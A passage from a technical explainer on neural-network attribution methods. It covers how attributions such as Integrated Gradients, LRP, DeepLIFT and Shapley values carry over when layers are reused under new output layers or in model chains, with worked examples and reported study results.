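| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 |

RelP did better in every comparison across eight models except on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, probably because the ratio of output to input is an average slope over a finite distance, and patching is a finite change. The correlations were lowest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Jafari and colleagues did not freeze the attention weights in these experiments, so their stand-in was only partly linear.

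It is less clear which frozen part matters most. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed normalization from GPT-2 models and found that this did not make attribution patching more accurate, although normalization had been an obvious candidate.

Arora and colleagues used the stand-in to find the neurons Llama 3.1 uses to match verbs to their subjects. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 others. Leaving about 200 top-ranked neurons in the feed-forward layers unchanged and fixing the rest at their average values preserved nearly all of the behaviour, while fixing only those 200 nearly destroyed it. Integrated Gradients needed more neurons to achieve the same result and took ten backward passes instead of one.

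The advantage was smaller on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how closely a selected part of a model reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Averaged over five tasks for Llama 3.1, RelP tied with the best method using ordinary gradients, both with an error of 0.08. The error was 0.10 for the best version of Integrated Gradients and 0.74 for a randomly selected part. Arora and colleagues nevertheless call RelP the best-performing method on this benchmark.

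*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has since taken the lead on that benchmark without using a stand-in. It learns its ranking of components by gradient descent on the real model. Each training step draws a random number k, mostly switches off all but the k top-ranked components, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original behaviour. The method scored 5.6 on the public leaderboard, where higher is better, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Because the training objective is close to what the benchmark measures, the score is strong evidence that the chosen components can sustain the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the intact model relies on them to the same degree.

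## Reusing layers under a new output layer or in another model

Developers often build on a trained network. They may freeze most of its layers (keep their weights fixed) and train only a new output layer, feed the frozen layers' outputs into a different kind of model, or continue training the whole network on new data. How much of an earlier attribution still applies depends on which of these they do.

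Suppose the reused layers turn an input x into m numbers, h₁(x), …, hₘ(x). We call these hidden features to distinguish them from the input features that an attribution scores.

### Frozen layers with a new linear output layer

A new linear output layer computes

F(x) = v₁h₁(x) + … + vₘhₘ(x) + b

The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so gradient times input for the new output is

xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ = sum over k of vₖ · (xᵢ · ∂hₖ/∂xᵢ)

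Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a line, and the average of a sum is also the sum of the averages. The Shapley value uses differences between two outputs. The constant b cancels in each difference, which leaves the same weighted sum of differences in the hidden features. For all three methods, therefore,

score of input i for F = sum over k of vₖ · (score of input i for hₖ)

provided that every score uses the same baseline. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) lists this additivity among the four properties that single out the Shapley value.

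The hidden units of the example network G, h₁ = ReLU(x1 − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x2), can serve as hidden features. At (3, 1) they equal 2 and 1. With a zero baseline, the scores for a new output 4h₁ − h₂ + 5 follow from the scores for the two units:

| Method | h₁ | h₂ | 4h₁ − h₂ + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (12, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (8, −1) |
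| Shapley value | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (8, −1) |

Someone who stores the scores for every hidden feature can therefore explain any later linear output without running the network again. For gradient methods on large networks, this rarely saves work. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 hidden features to its output layer, so for a colour photograph with 150,528 input values, this would mean storing about 308 million scores. Computing them takes 2,048 times as many backward passes as explaining one new class directly.

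Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, use the weighted sum to explain only part of an output. They look for a set of hidden features that guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other hidden features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. With a linear output layer, the guarantee is easy to check by giving every other feature its worst possible value. They then add up the Integrated Gradients maps of the chosen features alone. The guarantee requires hidden features with a limited range, such as 0 to 1, but ReLU features have no upper limit. It also applies to the hidden features, not the pixels, so keeping the highlighted pixels and changing the rest of the picture could still change the chosen features and the prediction.

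LRP allows the same shortcut if the new output layer uses LRP-0. In the reused layers, LRP multiplies relevance by fractions that depend on the input and the reused weights, but not on the new layer. LRP-0 gives hidden feature k a relevance of vₖhₖ, so the final scores are a sum of stored maps weighted by vₖ, where map k starts with relevance hₖ at hidden feature k alone. The reused layers can use any of the usual rules. Using the epsilon rule in the output layer only multiplies the whole map by a common factor.

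The shortcut fails when the output layer uses the z-plus rule, because the rule gives no relevance to features with negative weights and rescales the rest. For the output h₁ − h₂ at (3, 1), the stored z-plus maps are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted sum is (2, −1). Using z-plus in the output layer as well gives (1, 0). *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle et al., 2025) describes LRP maps under a linear output layer as linear superpositions of the maps for the hidden features. That is correct, but only LRP-0 guarantees that the coefficients are the layer's weights.

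### Equal predictions from different output layers

The weighted sum makes attributions depend directly on the output weights, and the usual way of training a classifier does not fully determine those weights. Take the hidden features (2, 1) and two classes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logits are 2 and 1. Now add (0, 3) to both weight vectors:

| | Original weights | Shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
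| Weights for class 1 and class 2 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 3), (0, 4) |
| Logits | 2, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Probabilities after softmax | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Scores for class 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Scores for class 1 minus class 2 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the second hidden feature goes from getting no credit for class 1 to getting more credit than the first. If the hidden features are the two units of G at (3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x1 and x2 the same scores as in the table.

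This does not violate implementation invariance, because an attribution for class 1 explains that class's logit, and the two output layers compute different logits. We can avoid the problem by explaining the difference between two logits instead. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so the predictions determine it, and adding the same amount to both logits does not change it. With many classes, we can explain the difference between the class's logit and either one rival's logit or the average of all the logits.

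OPTIMUS-Prime avoids the problem when choosing its hidden features, because it uses differences between class weights, which a shift doesn't change. But it draws the map with the predicted class's own weights, so a shift can change the picture even though the chosen features stay the same.

### What the training of the output layer does to attributions

Gairola and colleagues built two output layers related by such a shift and used LRP to explain the same class with each. On grids of photographs, 65.7 per cent of the positive attribution fell in the correct cell with one layer and 11.9 per cent with the other.

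They then tested whether ordinary training leads to differences of this kind. They froze ResNet-50 networks that had been trained with class labels, with image captions (CLIP), or with one of three methods that learn from unlabelled images (DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL). On top of each network, they trained two linear output layers on ImageNet. One used cross-entropy, the standard loss, which compares the softmax probabilities with the correct label. The other used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the answers to those questions but leaves the softmax probabilities the same, so it affects only the binary cross-entropy loss.

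They repeated the experiment with B-cos networks, which multiply each unit's weighted sum by a measure of how well its weights line up with its input. These networks are not piecewise linear, and they come with their own attribution method. The main test used 500 grids of 3 × 3 photographs for each model, so evenly spread scores would put 11.1 per cent in each photograph. Arrows go from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy.

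| Training of the frozen layers | Accuracy, ordinary network | Localisation, LRP | Accuracy, B-cos network | Localisation, B-cos method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 71.2 → 70.6 | 52 → 92 | 68.8 → 67.5 | 43 → 80 |
| MoCov2 | 67.5 → 66.9 | 50 → 80 | 66.3 → 65.4 | 48 → 81 |
| BYOL | 70.1 → 69.3 | 48 → 66 | 68.3 → 68.1 | 43 → 71 |
| Class labels | 75.5 → 75.6 | 9 → 32 | 72.4 → 73.7 | 15 → 87 |

For CLIP, LRP's localisation rose from 19 to 51 per cent. Integrated Gradients and LIME also improved, however the frozen layers had been trained. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on the B-cos networks. On image transformers, one attribution method gained between 4 and 16 percentage points, and two others gained less than 6.

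The remaining tests were less uniform:

- *Share of positive attribution inside the box around the object.* Binary cross-entropy did better in 11 of 12 combinations of method and training for B-cos networks, and in 9 of 12 for ordinary ones. The gains were larger for small objects.
- *Removing the least important pixels first.* Predictions should hold up well in this test. On ordinary networks, binary cross-entropy helped consistently only with LRP.
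- *Concentration of the scores.* LRP maps became more concentrated on fewer pixels. Grad-CAM maps became less so on the ordinary MoCov2 and BYOL networks.

Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the output layer is trained affects explanations more than how the layers below it are trained. Their localisation results support this strongly for LRP. They suggest that the shift is the cause, but their experiments do not establish this. Layers trained with different losses differ by more than a shift, as their different accuracies show. Under plain gradient descent, cross-entropy also leaves the sum of the class weight vectors unchanged, because its gradients for the classes sum to zero, so a large common shift would have to come from the initial weights. However, Gairola and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and can let the sum drift. Explaining differences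 between classes on the cross-entropy layers would test the suggested cause more directly, because it removes the shift and changes nothing else.

A map can also localise better without being more faithful. A logit may contain evidence that raises every class equally, and a map that shows this evidence describes the logit correctly, but it explains poorly why the network chose one class over another.

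### Frozen layers with a new nonlinear part

If the new part g is itself a network, the output is F(x) = g(h(x)) and no fixed weighted sum exists. Some methods can still combine a result for g with a stored result for h.

Slopes combine through the chain rule:

∂F/∂xᵢ = sum over k of ∂g/∂hₖ · ∂hₖ/∂xᵢ

The slopes ∂hₖ/∂xᵢ form the Jacobian of the reused layers. It does not depend on g, so we can store it for an input and multiply it by the gradient of any new g. Multiplying the result by xᵢ gives gradient times input. DeepLIFT's multipliers combine in the same way, and Shrikumar and colleagues prove that the combined scores still add up to the correct total. This requires the baseline for g to be h(x′), the hidden features that the reused layers produce from the original baseline.

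Integrated Gradients does not combine in this way. In G, suppose the hidden layer is reused and the output unit, g = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), is new. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the hidden features go from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Along the straight line between these points, h₁ is larger than h₂, so Integrated Gradients gives the hidden features scores of 2 and −1. Only x1 affects h₁ and only x2 affects h₂, so passing these scores down gives (2, −1), whereas applying Integrated Gradients to the whole network gives (1.5, −0.5).

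The results differ because the hidden features do not follow a straight line when the input does. As the input moves from (0, 0) to (3, 1), h₁ stays at zero for the first third of the way while h₂ rises, so the hidden features go from (0, 0) to (0, 1/3) before turning towards (2, 1). When the input is halfway along its path, they reach (0.5, 0.5), where the output unit switches on. From there h₁ rises by 1.5 and h₂ by 0.5, which gives the correct scores. Both results add up to 1, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

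The layer-by-layer calculation is correct if the hidden features move in a straight line. This happens when the reused layers have no biases and the baseline is zero. Otherwise we have to run Integrated Gradients on the whole network, or store the hidden features and their Jacobian at every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

Methods that use only outputs can more simply store the hidden features for each altered input. A Shapley calculation or an occlusion test then only has to run the new part, whether or not it is linear. *TVE* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to image transformers. For each patch of an image, it records the hidden features when the network receives only the patch and its neighbours, and again when it receives only the rest of the image. The patch's score for a new classifier is the difference between the logarithms of the classifier's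 outputs for these two sets of features. *TVE* also trains a separate network to predict all these hidden features in one pass, which is much faster but makes the scores approximate.

Replacing a linear output layer with a nonlinear network can improve accuracy without making the attributions more specific to a class. When Gairola and colleagues did this with ordinary networks of two or three layers, accuracy on ImageNet rose but localisation often fell. When they used B-cos layers instead, both usually rose. On frozen DINO layers, for example, replacing a linear layer with three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6 to 73.1 per cent and the localisation of Integrated Gradients from 70 to 89 per cent.

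### Shapley scores for chains of models

The reused network and the new part may be different kinds of model, or belong to different companies. A bank's model might take a credit score as one of its inputs, and that score might come from another firm's network. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, propose a method called G-DeepSHAP for such chains. It works backward, one model at a time:

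1. Compute scores for the last model's inputs, measured against one baseline.
2. Divide the score of each intermediate value by its change from the baseline. If the change is zero, use zero.
3. Multiply the result by the earlier model's own scores for that intermediate value, and add up the contributions to each input.
4. Repeat for many baselines and average the results.

Each model can use the attribution method that suits it, as long as the method is complete. Completeness keeps the total correct at every stage, because each intermediate value's score passes in full to the inputs that produced it. Chen and colleagues use exact Shapley values for linear models and decision trees, and DeepLIFT for networks.

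G-DeepSHAP only approximates the Shapley values of the inputs. Suppose the first model computes s = x1 + x2 and the second computes ReLU(s − 3). At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 1. The inputs contribute 3 and 1 to the change in s, so G-DeepSHAP attributes 0.75 of the output to x1 and 0.25 to x2. The Shapley values for the whole chain are 0.5 each, because neither input raises the output without the other.

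According to the 2021 preprint, the method is exact if every model in the chain is linear, but the zero rule in step 2 creates an exception. If the first model computes x1 − x2, the second passes the result on unchanged, and both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the intermediate value does not change. Both inputs therefore get attributions of 0, although their Shapley values are 1 and −1. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by using the gradient when a change is close to zero.

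Chen and colleagues tested G-DeepSHAP on a convolutional network whose hidden features fed a set of decision trees to recognise handwritten zeros. Gradient methods don't work here because a tree's output is flat almost everywhere. G-DeepSHAP ran about ten times as fast as methods that treat the whole model as a black box. When the researchers removed the top tenth of the pixels, its rankings predicted the effect better than those of LIME and KernelSHAP, and about as well as those of IME, a sampling method for Shapley values.

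Their credit example used home-equity loan data, with one model for a fraud score, another for a credit score, and a bank's model that combined both scores with the bank's own data. Explaining only the bank's model showed that the two scores mattered, so an applicant would learn little from it. Passing the attributions back through the score models showed that the fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the applicant had opened their oldest account, and the credit score on how recently they had missed payments. The companies could do this without sharing their models, but they would have to exchange attributions and agree on baselines.

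Chen and colleagues acknowledge that G-DeepSHAP does not guarantee implementation invariance. A credit applicant could therefore receive different reasons for the same decision if one firm rewrote its model without changing any of its scores. They suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions, which include credit decisions, but they consider these alternatives infeasible when several firms keep their models private.

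The last model in a chain can also be a loss function, so that the attribution explains a prediction's error. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from health surveys, then changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the later data. Attributions for the prediction looked much the same as before, but the mistake was visible in attributions for the error among people who had died, though not clearly among survivors.

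### Training the reused layers further

Once training changes the reused layers, the hidden features become different functions and their stored scores no longer apply. For example, if further training moves the bias of the first hidden unit in G from −1 to −0.5, the gradient at (3, 1) stays at (1, −1). But the Integrated Gradients scores change from (1.5, −0.5) to (2.25, −0.75), because the output unit now switches on a quarter of the way along the line instead of halfway. The gradient can also jump near a region's border, as it does when rounding changes the weights.

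*TVE* offers indirect evidence about real networks. Wang and colleagues trained their explanation network on an image transformer's original layers, then used it after further training had changed the whole transformer. Without adjustment, it identified important patches about as well as a version trained on the new layers for one pass through the data. This suggests that the important patches stayed broadly the same. However, they tested only one architecture, on cats and dogs and on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, which the original network had already learned. They measured how well the importance scores predicted the effect of removing patches, not how much the scores had changed.

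In *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2019) directly compared the attribution maps of 20 networks trained for different visual tasks, using about 1,000 images. For each image, they averaged the maps of each network's hidden features, then measured how similar the averaged maps were between networks. The similarities closely matched earlier measurements of how well each network's layers worked when reused for another task. But the networks were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show how one network's maps change with further training, and averaging over hidden features hides changes that cancel out.

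Both studies provide little evidence about how much further training changes an attribution. Results for pruned and distilled networks suggest that the change can be large, but in those networks compression and loss of accuracy also contribute to it. Anyone who wants to reuse old attributions after further training should recompute a sample of them and compare the individual scores as well as the predictions.

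### When to recompute

If the developers trained only some of the reused layers, findings about the layers below the lowest trained one remain valid. But batch normalization keeps updating its stored averages during training unless the developers switch this off, and new averages change the hidden features even if the weights are frozen.

| What changed | What remains valid | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|
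| New linear output layer | Gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores of each hidden feature; LRP maps if the new layer uses LRP-0 | The weighted sum |
| Same weight vector added to every class before a softmax | Attributions for differences between classes | Attributions for single logits |
| New nonlinear part | Jacobians, DeepLIFT multipliers, and hidden features stored for altered inputs | The new part's share of the calculation; Integrated Gradients for the complete network |
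| Last model in a chain | The earlier models' own scores | The last model's scores and the steps that pass them back |
| Earlier model in a chain | Scores of models that do not depend on its output | Its own scores and those of every later model that uses its output |
| Some reused layers trained further | Results for the unchanged layers below them | Everything from the lowest trained layer upward, and the final attribution |
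| Normalization averages updated | Results for the layers below the first updated one | Everything above, and the final attribution |
| New baseline | Gradients and gradient times input | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley scores |
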